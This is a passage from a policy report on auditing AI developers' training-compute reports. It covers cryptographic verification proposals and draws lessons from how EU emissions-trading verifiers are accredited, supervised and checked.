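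1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the starting model, the training data and an exact description of one training step. It also declares a maximum number of operations.
2. During training, its machines publish hashes of their intermediate results at every step, each linked to the one before. An independent tap hashes the traffic between machines, which makes it much harder to invent a run that never happened.
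3. The auditor picks steps, and individual numbers within them, at random. The developer re-runs the chosen steps and produces a proof that the numbers follow from the description and data it committed to at the start.
4. Each proof also carries a running total of operations.

The total follows a simple rule:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step(t)

F(t) is the compute used up to step t, and F_step(t) is the compute for that step alone, which follows from the committed description. A proof is valid only if F(t) never exceeds the declared maximum. The auditor never sees the description, and learns only the model's approximate size and its number of layers.

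A developer that wanted to hide compute would have to use a larger model, more data or more steps than it had declared. A larger model would not match the hashes from before training, and counting steps at the tap would reveal any extra ones. Extra data would show up in random checks. Seven checks would give a 99% chance of catching a developer that used twice the declared data, and 49 would give the same chance if it used 10% more than declared. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such checks on a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

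That figure leaves out most of the expense. A re-run is a useful check only if it gives exactly the same result, and GPUs normally add numbers in a varying order, which changes how they round. Forcing them to use one order slows down training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the cost, including hashing, at 2% to 10% of the training budget, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. The slowdown figures come from tests of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, a far smaller scale than the Llama run. A developer might accept this price as part of a treaty, but it seems high for confirming one number in a domestic report.

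The method is also unfinished. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months and list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, which nobody has yet done in this way for a full language model using the arithmetic that GPUs perform. A fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the method. The current design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or runs spread over several data centres. Leading developers increasingly rely on all three, so a first version might not work for the models that matter most to regulators.

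Purpose-built chips would take longer still, six to ten years by the same estimate. In one design, from *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), secure processors would attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result, stating how many operations had gone into it. Adding up the receipts would give the finished model's training compute, as long as the system did not count the same work twice.

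Forecasts for the whole field vary widely. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computation today but could do so after five years of serious effort. The experts behind the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief disagreed about hardware that would satisfy rival states. The optimists thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, and the pessimists thought it was impossible.

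### Whether a verified total is enough

Some supporters of technical verification think a compute total would be of little use even if it were certain to be right. Cankaya imagines an agreement in which the United States, China and other countries promise to use only approved models and to prevent their use in fraud, covert influence campaigns and weapons work. Knowing that a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train would not show whether anyone had kept these promises. Cankaya therefore wants evidence detailed enough to identify every pass of data through a model. Baker and colleagues make the milder point that a rule limiting the number of operations might fail to reduce the risk it was meant to address, even if an inspector could verify beyond doubt that a model had stayed under the limit.

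This is a good objection to a treaty that relies on compute totals, but a weak one to auditing compute reports under domestic law. The EU's AI Act attaches duties to a total, so an auditor has to check that total even if it is a poor measure of risk.

The two settings also involve very different adversaries. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which a government conspires with all its companies, has some of the world's best hackers and may have tampered with the chips. A developer that reports to the European Commission has no such help from a government. Cloud companies and chip suppliers keep their own records, and employees can report fraud without fearing their own government. Several researchers seem to accept different answers for the two settings. Brundage, for instance, co-wrote both Baker and colleagues' report on treaties and the proposal for private auditors.

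Cankaya's own reasoning about deterrence supports this reply. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. Imperfect checks can therefore deter anyone who needs to stay hidden. A company that files a false compute report has to keep the secret for years, including from staff who may leave for a competitor.

The developer still writes its own logs. Using an idea from the technical proposals, it could send the regulator hashes of those logs every day during a run, without taps or new chips. It could then no longer rewrite the logs afterwards to bring a total below 10^25 FLOP, though it could still falsify them from the first day. Nobody seems to have proposed this specifically for compute reports, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board recommends a gradual approach that would begin with cryptographic audit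 trails, self-reporting or both.

### Where the views part

Supporters of private auditors, public inspectors and technical verification all want someone other than the developer to check its claims. Their disagreements come down to a handful of practical questions, and the EU's emissions verifiers have experience with most of them:

- Do auditors catch errors when the company they are checking pays them? Brundage and colleagues count on reputation and oversight to keep private auditors honest, while Stein and colleagues expect leniency from auditors who hope for repeat business.
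- Who supervises the auditors? It could be a new oversight board, a government department or an accreditation body. Even a network tap needs somebody to inspect it.
- Who should pay? If the money comes from the developer, it matters whether the developer also chooses who receives it.
- What must auditors know, and what must they see? An accountant with access to cloud bills, an engineer with access to training logs and a cryptographer with a set of hashes would each catch different kinds of error.
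- How exact must they be? Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would look for a 10% excess in training data, but without utilisation records the hardware-based formula can be off by a factor of three.
- Are there enough qualified people? Private firms, the AI Office and the builders of verification devices would all be recruiting from the small group who understand large training runs, and so would the developers.

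## How well verification has worked in the EU ETS

Companies have paid verifiers to check their emissions reports since the EU ETS began, so two decades of experience ought to show whether auditors catch errors in paying clients' figures. The European Commission's *The functioning of the European carbon market in 2024* (2025), the main yearly report on the system, describes verifiers' compliance with the rules as high. But the evidence for this is mostly a count of sanctions, which depends on how hard anyone looked for violations.

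### The figures for 2024

Every country in the system sends the Commission an annual account of how it applied the rules. The accounts for 2024 contain few signs of problems. No verifier lost its accreditation. Romania suspended one verifier's accreditation, and Denmark and France each reduced one verifier's scope of accreditation, the list of activities it may verify. For 2023, the countries reported two such reductions and no suspensions.

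Four countries recorded 45 complaints about verifiers and resolved them all. Five countries recorded 50 non-conformities, meaning failures by verifiers to follow the rules, and resolved 37 of them. The other countries reported none. Croatia, which has accredited three verifiers, accounted for 23 of the 50 non-conformities, while Germany, which has accredited 17, reported none. Denmark, which also has three, recorded 14 complaints and closed another 36 from earlier years. The difference between Croatia and Germany probably has less to do with the quality of their verifiers than with Croatian officials recording faults that officials elsewhere settle informally or never notice.

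Competent authorities can still reject a report after it has been verified. In 2024, they rejected verified reports from 37 installations, about 0.4% of all installations, 14 for non-compliance and 23 for other reasons. France accounted for 30 of the 37. No authority rejected an aircraft operator's report. Errors were also rare a decade earlier, when authorities found them in 0.2% of verified reports for both 2013 and 2014, according to the Commission's November 2015 report.

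### How closely authorities check verified reports

Nearly all authorities check that reports are complete and internally consistent. The European Commission's figures for eight countries show that practice varies widely beyond that.

| Country | Reports analysed in detail | Reports compared with other data | On-site inspections | Verified reports rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 5% | 100% | Yes | 0 |
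| Belgium | 10% | 30% | None reported | 1 |
| Germany | 27% | No figure | None reported | 0 |
| France | 30% | 100% | Yes | 30 |
| Denmark | 72% | 78% | None reported | 0 |
| Netherlands | 100% | No figure | Yes | 0 |
| Poland | 100% | 20% | Yes | 3 |
| Portugal | 100% | 100% | Yes | 0 |

Fourteen countries say they analysed every report in detail. Many are small, like Malta and Luxembourg, but Poland and the Netherlands are not. Italy and Spain, which are among the system's larger members, gave no figures for any of the checks on installations, and neither did Romania.

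The percentages may not be comparable across countries, because the Commission's tables do not define "detailed analysis" and countries may interpret it differently. Sweden's 5% also probably understates how carefully its authority checked reports, since it compared every report with other data.

The countries that analysed the largest share of reports in detail did not reject the most. The Netherlands, Norway, Finland and Portugal analysed every report and rejected none, while France analysed 30% and rejected 30 reports. Dutch and Portuguese verifiers may be better. Their authorities may also ask for a corrected report instead of formally rejecting the first one, which would keep the error out of the statistics. Or detailed analysis may not reliably expose errors, because an official reading a report at a desk can rarely tell that a verifier missed something.

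### Why a low number of sanctions proves little

The number of wrong reports that authorities reject depends on two things that nobody observes directly:

R = N × e × d

The official figures don't show how many wrong reports verifiers let through, because authorities may not notice them all. For 2024, authorities rejected 14 of roughly 8,704 verified reports for non-compliance, counting one report per installation. If authorities noticed every wrong report, verifiers let through only 14, or 0.16%. If authorities noticed one in twenty, verifiers let through about 280. At one in a hundred, the number would be about 1,400, or 16% of all reports.

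The same problem affects sanctions against verifiers. An accreditation body suspends a verifier when it learns of poor work, and it learns less if authorities seldom check the reports a verifier has approved. A country's record of zero suspensions can therefore reflect either excellent verifiers or inattentive officials.

The system's high compliance rate also does not show how well verification has worked, because the authority compares the allowances an operator surrenders with the emissions that operator reported. According to the Commission, operators responsible for more than 99% of emissions met their obligations on time, and the penalty for surrendering too few allowances is steep, at €100 a tonne before adjustment for inflation. But if the glassworks left out the gas it burned in August and the verifier missed the omission, it would surrender allowances for only the other eleven months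 and still count as fully compliant.

When an operator has no acceptable verified report, the authority makes a deliberately high estimate of its emissions. The Commission reports that in 2024, authorities in 12 countries made such estimates for 62 installations, some for several years at once. This figure includes cases in which verifiers refused to approve a report, but it also counts reports that arrived late or broke the monitoring rules, so it does not measure how often verifiers refused.

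The Commission's tables do not include the number of misstatements that verifiers required operators to correct before signing. That number would be useful but ambiguous, since a verifier who found no errors might have had careful clients or might not have looked.

The authorities could distinguish good verification from weak detection by having a random sample of reports verified a second time and measuring the error rate. The second verifier would need the same access as the first, but could not know the first one's conclusions or be paid by the operator. Researchers did something similar with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. If second checks of 300 randomly chosen reports, only about 3% of a year's verifications, found no material errors, the authorities could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below 1%.

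### What the Court of Auditors found in the files

The most thorough outside examination, *The integrity and implementation of the EU ETS* (European Court of Auditors, 2015), covers an earlier period, 2008 to 2012. The Court audits how EU institutions and member states carry out EU policies. It chose seven countries for the volume and type of their emissions. Its staff visited the authorities in France, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom, collected documents from Greece and Spain, and reviewed the authorities' files on 150 installations. They had no right to enter the installations, so they could judge how well the authorities had supervised the process but not whether an installation's emissions figure was right.

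The files often lacked detail. Verification reports had no standard format, so an authority could not always tell what the verifier had done or concluded. Some problems recurred year after year, such as meters not calibrated on time or tests by a laboratory without the right accreditation. In most of the seven countries, the Court found no evidence that the authority had acted on these repeated findings.

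Many verifiers reported no problems at all, even at large and complicated installations or ones with little experience of emissions monitoring. In Italy this was true of most reports the Court examined, whereas most verifiers in the United Kingdom did report findings, although both countries worked under the same EU guidelines. It seems more likely that British verifiers looked harder or recorded more of what they saw than that British plants were worse run. In some French cases the Court could check directly, and it found that certain verifiers never mentioned a problem in the statements they sent to the authority, although their internal reports contained findings.

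One Italian case comes close to what critics of client-paid auditing would predict. A verifier reported many problems at an installation for three years, and nothing in the file showed whether the operator had solved them. For 2010 the operator hired a different verifier, who reported none. The operator may have fixed the problems or found a verifier who asked fewer questions, and the authority could not tell which from its file.

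Nobody was well placed to judge the quality of verification. The authorities relied heavily on verifiers' work, but none of them specifically checked its quality, because they considered this the accreditation bodies' job. EU guidelines allowed them to ask for a verifier's internal report, but none of the authorities in the seven countries did. The accreditation bodies lacked the authorities' direct access to the full emissions reports. In Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom, authorities and accreditation bodies did not regularly exchange information about the quality of verification. Italy did not divide these jobs at the time. Its authority approved 23 verifiers itself but did not regularly assess their work afterwards.

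Authorities also seldom carried out their own EU ETS inspections. Of the five countries the Court visited, only the United Kingdom inspected installations specifically for the EU ETS, and the share it inspected fell from about 5% in 2008 to about 1% in 2012. Officials in other countries visited the same plants, but to check on waste or other kinds of pollution.

The monitoring plans were often weak too. Verifiers check reports against these plans, so a verifier who faithfully followed a bad plan would approve a bad figure. In Poland, local authorities checked only that a plan contained the basic elements and did not visit the plant to see whether the plan matched it. In France, inspectors in the same region could review plans differently. Greece, Italy and Spain were up to two years late in introducing plans for the new period, and authorities formally approved some of them only in 2010.

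The Court concluded that all this had reduced the assurance that verification provided. It did not estimate how many emissions reports were wrong or by how much, so its findings show that the safeguards were weak but not that companies took advantage of them.

The best-known crimes of those years were tax fraud in allowance trading and the theft of allowances from accounts, neither of which involved emissions reports. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that the tax fraud cost about €5 billion between June 2008 and December 2009. The lack of equally well-known reporting fraud is weak evidence that emissions reports were honest, because a factory that understates its gas use doesn't leave the missing money and complaining victim that fraudulent trading does.

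### What changed after 2012

New rules had been in force for two years when the Court published its report. The Commission's replies list the changes relevant to the Court's criticisms.

| Weakness in 2008–2012 | Rule from 2013 | Evidence for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Verification reports had no standard format | EU law sets the required contents, and the Commission publishes a template | No figure |
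| Verifiers' findings came back every year | Operators must tell the authority how they will deal with them | No figure |
| Nobody checked the quality of verifiers' work | Accreditation bodies must supervise verifiers continuously | 50 non-conformities, all from five countries |
| Authorities rarely inspected installations | Still no duty to inspect | 18 countries carried out inspections |

The rule on continuous supervision addresses the Court's most serious criticism. Accreditation bodies are supposed to notice when a verifier never reports problems or when its internal file does not match the report it issued. These are the patterns the Court had found in Italy and France. The Council of the European Union's *Special Report No 06/2015 from the European Court of Auditors* (2015), the member states' formal response, said the stronger rules "should lead to improved implementation". This was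 a reasonable expectation, but it had not yet been confirmed in 2015.

The Commission resisted the idea that authorities should do much more checking of their own, arguing that repeating the whole verification would be counterproductive and add costs. This is a fair point, since verifiers would be unnecessary if officials redid every check. But it does not count against rechecking a small random sample, which is needed to find out whether the verifiers are any good.

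Inspections have become more common. European Commission guidance describes them as generally accepted best practice but notes that EU law on emissions trading does not require them. Eighteen countries, including France, Greece, Poland and Spain, inspected installations in 2024, while Germany and Italy did not. The Commission's figures do not show how many installations each country inspected or what the inspectors found.

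In a later review, the consultancy Ecofys (2016) interviewed competent authorities, accreditation bodies and verifiers, using interviewers trained to apply a common questionnaire. It also collected information on individual cases. Such interviews can establish whether an authority has a procedure and whether its staff follow it. They are less useful for measuring misreporting, because interviewees cannot report errors that all of them missed.

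### A verified report that was wrong

A German court case shows how a wrong figure can get past a verifier without anyone falsifying a record. Nordzucker, a sugar producer, also dried beet pulp to make animal feed. In line with guidance at the time, its emissions report left out the drying equipment, and an independent verifier approved the report. The German authority found the problem only after the deadline for surrendering allowances, according to Mondaq's *EU Court of Justice rules on consequences for operators who understate emissions*. Nordzucker corrected its figures and surrendered the missing allowances, but the authority still demanded a penalty of €106,920.

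The dispute went to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2015), which ruled in Nordzucker's favour. According to vLex's *EU Court Of Justice Rules On Consequences For Operators Who Understate Emissions*, authorities should not impose the penalty for missing allowances when a check after the deadline reveals that an operator understated its emissions by mistake. A verified report therefore gave an honest operator some legal protection even if its figure was too low.

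The fuel bills could show how much fuel the whole site had bought, but not whether the dryer belonged in the report. The verifier had to decide that, and the authority later disagreed. Compute auditors would face similar decisions about which operations to include. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether an auditor's approval should protect a developer from a fine if the AI Office later counted differently. Such protection seems fair for an honest mistake, but it would make a lenient auditor more valuable to developers.

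### Testing the figures themselves

The Commission and the Court of Auditors both looked mainly at procedures. Testing whether the emissions figures are true requires evidence that the verifier did not handle. Besides second verifications, there are two obvious sources of such evidence.

One is other people's records. An authority that obtained a gas supplier's sales figures could compare them with the glassworks' reported gas use, and would see at once that August was missing. In 2024, 18 countries compared at least some installations' reports with other data, and 12 of them did so for every report. These comparisons could be the best evidence in the system, but the Commission's tables do not specify which data the authorities used or how many discrepancies they found. A supplier's records also would not reveal an error in the chemistry, such as a wrong figure for the carbon in the limestone.

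The other is the pattern of the reported figures. Installations that emit more than 50,000 tonnes a year must meet stricter monitoring requirements, and countries may exempt installations below 25,000 tonnes from the system if other measures apply to them. In 2024, fifteen countries had exempted 621 installations. Operators just above either threshold have a reason to report a little less. If many did so, the published figures would contain unusually many installations at 49,000 tonnes and unusually few at 51,000.

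A cluster of plants reporting emissions just below a threshold would justify a closer look, but it would not prove misreporting, because a plant can also stay below a threshold by producing less. An even spread would not rule out misreporting either. An operator saves the price of one allowance for every tonne it hides, whether the plant emits 30,000 tonnes or 300,000, so most of the incentive to understate emissions is unrelated to the thresholds, and the resulting misreporting would not produce a cluster.

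### What the record implies for compute audits

Emissions reports are comparatively easy to audit because auditors can check them against fuel invoices. The EU ETS is therefore a reasonable guide to auditing compute when a developer rents chips from a cloud company, whose bills can serve the same purpose. It is a much weaker guide when a developer trains on its own chips, and even proven success in verifying emissions would then be poor evidence that auditors could verify compute.

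The failures carry over to compute auditing more easily. Some Italian verifiers reported no findings, and some authorities assumed that someone else was checking the verifiers. Neither problem depended on the physics of emissions, and if anything, both would be more likely with compute, where mistakes are harder to notice. If the AI Office received the reports while national accreditation bodies supervised the auditors, the scheme would recreate the division that the Court criticised, unless the law required the two to share information.

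Some of this would be easier for AI because there are few large training runs. A gap like the one between Sweden's 5% and Portugal's 100% need not arise, and the AI Office could even pay for a second audit of every run.

But having so few reports also makes it hard to judge the auditors. Suppose one in twenty of the reports they approve is wrong. In a year with 30 reports, there would be about a 21% chance that all 30 were right, and second audits would find no errors. It would take several years of results to distinguish these auditors from much better ones, and training methods might have changed by then. A test for reports clustered just below 10^25 FLOP would also have too few cases, and any cluster it found could be innocent, since a developer may legally plan a smaller run to avoid the threshold.

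A compute scheme would therefore need to collect more informative figures than the EU ETS publishes, starting in its first year. The most useful would be the result of every second audit and every correction an auditor required before signing, with the correction's size in FLOP and its cause. An 8% correction for a fine-tuning run the developer had left out, for example, would reveal something about both the developer and the auditor. A count of suspended auditors would add very little, since it would probably be zero for years.

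## How verifiers are accredited and supervised

The European Commission's 2018 regulation on verification sets out how a firm becomes an accredited verifier and how it can lose that status. Suppose a small engineering firm wants to start verifying glassworks.

### From application to certificate

The firm applies for accreditation in specific activity groups listed in the regulation. One group includes glassmaking, cement, lime and ceramics, and a firm accredited only for that group could not sign a report for an oil refinery.

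A firm applying for accreditation files the criteria it uses to judge whether its staff are competent, and the results for everyone involved in verification. It also describes how it stays impartial and how it documents each verification. The accreditation body can later compare the firm's conduct with what it filed.

The accreditation body then appoints an assessment team. At least one member must know how companies monitor emissions in the activity concerned and be able to judge verifications in that activity. The team reads the firm's documents, visits its offices and reviews a sample of its verification files. It also observes the firm's staff at work without interfering, which is called witnessing. At a glassworks, an assessor could see whether the lead auditor asked for the gas meter's calibration certificate or took the manager's word that it existed. The firm must correct any failures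 the team finds. If the accreditation body is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to five years.

Operators may hire only approved verifiers, so a new firm has no emissions verifications for an assessor to witness. European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, addresses this in EA-6/03, which its members must follow. The document allows an accreditation body to approve a firm without clients after assessing its office and the competence of its staff (EA, 2022). The firm must then announce its verifications in advance so that an assessor can watch one of the first of each kind. Until then, its clients rely on a verifier that no assessor has seen at work. If the firm performs badly when watched, the accreditation body may start to suspend or withdraw its accreditation.

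### Yearly supervision and sanctions

Every year, the accreditation body must visit the firm's offices again and observe some of its staff at work. It reassesses the firm before the certificate expires and can also carry out an extraordinary assessment at any time.

EA-6/03 sorts the activity groups into nine clusters by the skills they require. In each five-year cycle, the accreditation body should witness at least one verification in every cluster the verifier covers and review at least one file in every activity group. A verifier with about 93 installations, the average, would complete about 465 verifications in five years, so witnessing one a year would cover about 1% of its work.

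Firms also know about witnessed visits in advance. By 15 November, the firm must tell the accreditation body when and where it plans to carry out verifications and who will be on each team. By 31 December, the accreditation body sends the competent authority a work programme that includes the expected dates of witnessed visits. Auditors probably take more care when they know an assessor is coming, so witnessing is better evidence of their ability than of their usual work. The files are the only check on verifications that no assessor witnesses.

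The accreditation body and the competent authority must also exchange results every year. By 1 June, the accreditation body reports what it found through surveillance, which complaints it received and what it did about them. The authority must pass on what it learned from checking verified reports, inspecting plants and reading verifiers' internal files. If this includes evidence that a verifier broke the rules, the accreditation body must treat it as a complaint. It has three months to deal with any complaint, whether from an authority, an operator or anyone else with an interest, and must let the verifier respond.

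These duties address the lack of communication that the European Court of Auditors criticised, but an authority can only pass on what it has found.

When a verifier breaks the rules, the accreditation body may suspend its accreditation, withdraw it or reduce its scope. In some cases it has no choice. It must suspend the accreditation or restrict its scope if the verifier:

- commits a serious breach of the regulation;
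- repeatedly and persistently fails to meet its requirements; or
- breaches the accreditation body's own terms.

The accreditation body must withdraw a verifier's accreditation if the verifier does not fix the problem that led to a suspension, if it deliberately gives false information or conceals information, or if one of its senior managers or verification staff is found guilty of fraud. The verifier can appeal, but the sanction takes effect as soon as the verifier receives the decision. A public database lists each verifier's scope of accreditation and any sanctions against it.

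The regulation does not give accreditation bodies the power to fine verifiers. They have few options between asking for corrections and stopping a firm from doing some or all of its work, which may be one reason they reported only three such sanctions for 2024.

### Who supervises the accreditation bodies

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) requires each EU country to have a single national accreditation body, though a country that finds this uneconomic can use another country's. Accreditation bodies may not compete with one another, and a firm normally has to apply in its own country, so one that fails there cannot simply apply to a more lenient body in another country.

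An accreditation body may not verify emissions reports, advise verifiers or have a financial interest in a verifier. Its tasks must also be clearly separate from those of the competent authority. A competent authority that distrusts a verifier therefore cannot withdraw the verifier's accreditation itself and has to convince the accreditation body to act.

EA organises the peer evaluation of accreditation bodies. Evaluators from other countries' bodies read the accreditation body's documents, visit its office and watch its assessors at work, for example as they observe an auditor at a glassworks. A task force reviews the evaluators' report and makes a recommendation to a council, which has one representative from each EA member and takes the final decision.

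Under mutual recognition, other EU countries must accept the certificates issued by an accreditation body that has passed its peer evaluation, so a verifier accredited in France can work in Poland without applying again. They must also accept certificates from a body that is still being evaluated, as long as the evaluators have found no breach of the regulation.

The European Commission (2026) expected to propose legislation to revise this framework in the third quarter of 2026. EA's (2025) position paper defended the present system, citing a 2022 report in which the Commission called the system's legal framework solid and effective. EA has an obvious interest in the outcome, and praise for the legal framework is not evidence that accredited firms do accurate work.

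### How strict peer evaluation is

The best available figures are in EA's *MLA Report 2025* (2026), named after the multilateral agreement under which accreditation bodies recognise each other's work. Evaluators found 106 non-conformities in 17 evaluations in 2025, about six per evaluation. The consequences are rarely severe. The council took decisions on 13 accreditation bodies that year, and all kept their status in the fields under review. Between 2021 and 2025, there were 85 evaluations and one suspension.

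Accreditation bodies may simply correct their faults before the council decides. Besides approving reports, the council scheduled an extraordinary evaluation of Italy's accreditation body and a follow-up evaluation of Croatia's in 2025. A European Commission observer attends its meetings.

But the council has reasons to be lenient. Its voting members represent accreditation bodies, each of which will be evaluated in turn. A suspension could also harm every firm that the suspended body had accredited, even those whose work was good, because other countries would no longer have to accept their certificates.

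It is also unclear how much attention emissions verification receives in these evaluations, because accreditation bodies cover everything from medical laboratories to product certifiers. Validation and verification, the category that includes emissions verifiers, accounted for 287 of the 35,435 accreditations in 2025, or 0.8%. It also has the fewest evaluators for its size. EA reports 0.56 evaluators for each accreditation body active in the category. At that ratio, the 27 active bodies have about 15 evaluators between them. The figure for testing laboratories is 2.69 per body. The shortage matters because the regulation requires peer evaluators to have specific knowledge of emissions trading, and it would probably be worse for compute auditors.

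### The standards behind a certificate

An accreditation body assesses a verifier against several documents. France's accreditation body, for example, lists its verifiers as accredited to two international standards as well as the EU regulation (Cofrac's *Accredited EU ETS verifiers according to Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067*). The last column of the table is an inference about whether each document could also be used to accredit compute auditors.

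| Document | Applies to | What it governs | Use for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | How they assess firms, take decisions and remain impartial | Could apply as it stands |
| ISO/IEC 17029 | Firms that validate or verify claims of any kind | General rules on competence, impartiality and process | Could apply as it stands |
| ISO 14065 | Firms that verify greenhouse-gas figures | Additional requirements for that subject | Needs a counterpart |
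| EA-6/03 | Accreditation bodies | How to assess EU ETS verifiers, including what to witness | Needs a counterpart |
| Regulation 2018/2067 | Verifiers and accreditation bodies | Legal duties, deadlines and sanctions | Needs a counterpart |

An assessor could use the general documents to check whether a compute auditor followed its own procedures, but not to judge whether those procedures were adequate, for instance whether the auditor had tested enough utilisation records or had been right to accept a cluster-wide average. The Commission's guidelines on calculating training compute would fill part of this gap, but they are written for developers and do not cover how an auditor should test a figure.

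Accreditation is more developed for another kind of AI audit. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, the policies and procedures that an organisation uses to govern its AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published on 7 July 2025, sets requirements for the firms that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 (iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025)). It includes specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff because the market is new, according to BSI's *Information technology artificial intelligence requirements for bodies providing audit and certification*.

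Accreditation bodies adopted ISO/IEC 42006 quickly. Canada's accreditation body used a draft of the standard to accredit its first certifier and switched to the final text after publication (IAF (2025)). By November 2025, the British certification firm BSI had accreditation from the British and Dutch bodies (BSI (2025)), and in March 2026 it gained accreditation from the American body ANAB (BSI (2026)). ANAB also accredited the German firm DQS (DQS (2026)) and, in August 2026, the American firm ControlCase (ControlCase (2026)).

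ISO/IEC 42006 is encouraging, but it covers certifying AI management systems rather than auditing compute reports. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. A certifier might confirm that a developer has a procedure for recording training compute without checking whether the total is right. EA makes the same distinction for emissions, describing verification as closer to an audit of data than to an audit of management systems. Accreditation to certify AI management systems would therefore be weak evidence that a firm could audit a compute report.

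### Assessors who understand training runs

An assessor who has never worked with training logs might not notice a compute auditor accepting a false utilisation figure. The emissions rules allow accreditation bodies to add technical experts to an assessment team, under the lead assessor's direction. For compute, these experts might come from universities or government laboratories. Engineers who work for developers would know more about recent training methods, but they would be judging the firms that audit their employers or their employers' competitors.

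Accreditation bodies seem to have little of this expertise in-house. EA held two workshops on AI for its members in October 2025, both about how accreditation bodies could use AI in their own work, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Expertise in auditing AI management systems must have grown since then, but it would not necessarily help an assessor read the logs of a large cluster.

Accreditation bodies have long experience of taking on new fields. By the end of 2025, 152 EU laws relevant to accreditation were in place, ten more than a year earlier. Adding a field can take years. For biobanking, the storage of biological samples for research, EA had trained evaluators by 2023, completed the first evaluation in 2025 and planned to launch mutual recognition in October 2026. Compute might take longer, because biobanking already had an international standard, published in 2018.

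EA has asked EU lawmakers to avoid "automatic" transfers of accreditation from one law to another. Under such a transfer, nobody would have assessed the firm for the new task, and the accreditation body would not supervise it there. The objection is convincing for compute, because a firm could be excellent at checking gas meters and not know how to interpret a training log. An accredited emissions verifier or AI certifier would therefore have to apply for an extension of its scope before auditing compute.

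### Witnessing an auditor with three clients

Witnessing depends on a steady supply of audits, but an auditor with few clients costs little to supervise closely. Suppose a compute auditor has three clients, each of which completes one reportable training run a year. The auditor would carry out 15 audits in five years. If an assessor witnessed one each year, that would cover a third of the audits, compared with about 1% for the average emissions verifier. The accreditation body could also read every file.

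But training runs do not follow the calendar. If each developer instead had a 50% chance of completing a reportable run in any year, independently of the others, the chance of a year without a single audit would be 0.5^3, or 12.5%. The chance of at least one such year during a five-year certificate would be:

1 − (1 − 0.125)^5 ≈ 49%

A yearly witnessing rule like the emissions system's would thus have an even chance of being impossible to follow. It would make more sense to tie witnessing to the number of audits, for example by requiring it for the first two and then for one in three.

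Splitting accreditation by type of work would make the problem worse. Suppose the rules had separate activity groups for training on rented chips, training on a developer's own chips and training by trial and error, and an auditor had one client in each. If one client left, the auditor would have no work in that group. Under EA-6/03, the accreditation body must suspend or withdraw an unused activity group by the next reassessment unless the auditor can show continued competence in an equivalent way. A developer could then threaten part of the auditor's accreditation, as well as its income, by threatening to change auditors. Broad activity groups would reduce this risk, but they would also let auditors take on work they had never done.

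A compute audit would also give an assessor less to observe. Much of the work would consist of people querying databases for weeks, and the assessor could hardly watch all of it. It might be better for the assessor to rerun some of the auditor's queries on the same logs and compare the results. Developers would then have to give another outsider access to their confidential records.

Accreditation bodies could reduce their dependence on real clients by using proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results. For compute, the sample would be a set of artificial training records with a known total and planted errors, such as a missing fine-tuning run or a block of GPU-hours with inflated idle time. Every applicant, including new firms without clients, would receive the same records. The test would show whether auditors could find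 errors, but not whether they would insist on correcting them when a paying client objected.

### Who should accredit compute auditors

Existing accreditation bodies have the procedures, the legal basis and experience of staying independent of the firms they assess, but they lack knowledge of AI training. EU law allows one country to rely on another's accreditation body, so one or two bodies could acquire this knowledge and serve the whole EU. It would be wasteful for all 27 countries to acquire it for a few dozen audits a year.

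Brundage and colleagues prefer a dedicated public regulator modelled on the PCAOB, the US body that oversees company auditors. The 2002 law that created the PCAOB required it to inspect audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors select completed audits and examine the files. Because training runs are irregular, this would suit them better than waiting for an audit to witness. The PCAOB can also fine firms.

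Fines would be particularly useful for supervising compute auditors. If only four or five firms were qualified, an accreditation body might hesitate to suspend one because that could leave developers without an auditor. A regulator could fine the firm and still keep it in business. The main objection is the cost of employing specialists to inspect the audits. An agency with enough of them to inspect a few dozen audits a year might be able to carry out the audits itself, as some supporters of public inspection would like.

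AI safety institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced models. Their staff understand training runs better than accreditation bodies do, but the institutes have little of those bodies' experience in licensing firms. Britain's AI Security Institute has also relied largely on developers' voluntary cooperation for access to models, which could make it reluctant to support an auditor in a dispute with a developer. The nearest EU equivalent is the AI Office. The emissions rules keep accreditation separate from enforcement, so a scheme that followed them could not give the AI Office both jobs.

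According to DEHSt, the German emissions trading authority, Germany's national accreditation body approves firms as verifiers, while a second organisation, DAU, certifies individuals who work alone. EU rules permit this division if the second organisation meets equivalent standards. A compute scheme could use the same arrangement to certify individual academics for the pool of publicly appointed experts that Stein and colleagues suggest.

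The EU's most practical choice is probably to use one or two existing accreditation bodies, with technical experts on loan from universities or safety institutes. The United States has no single accreditation body established by law, so a state could either recognise a private accreditor such as ANAB or give the task to a regulator.

Peer evaluation would still be difficult. If only one European body accredited compute auditors, no other would have experience with the work, and EA would have to find evaluators elsewhere, perhaps among accreditors in North America. Mutual recognition would also be less valuable than it is for emissions, where a verifier's certificate is valuable partly because other countries' authorities must accept it. Developers send their EU compute reports only to the European Commission. EA's plan for biobanking required at least two accreditation bodies to pass peer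 evaluation before mutual recognition could begin, and the same minimum would be sensible for compute.

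## Keeping auditors independent of the companies they audit

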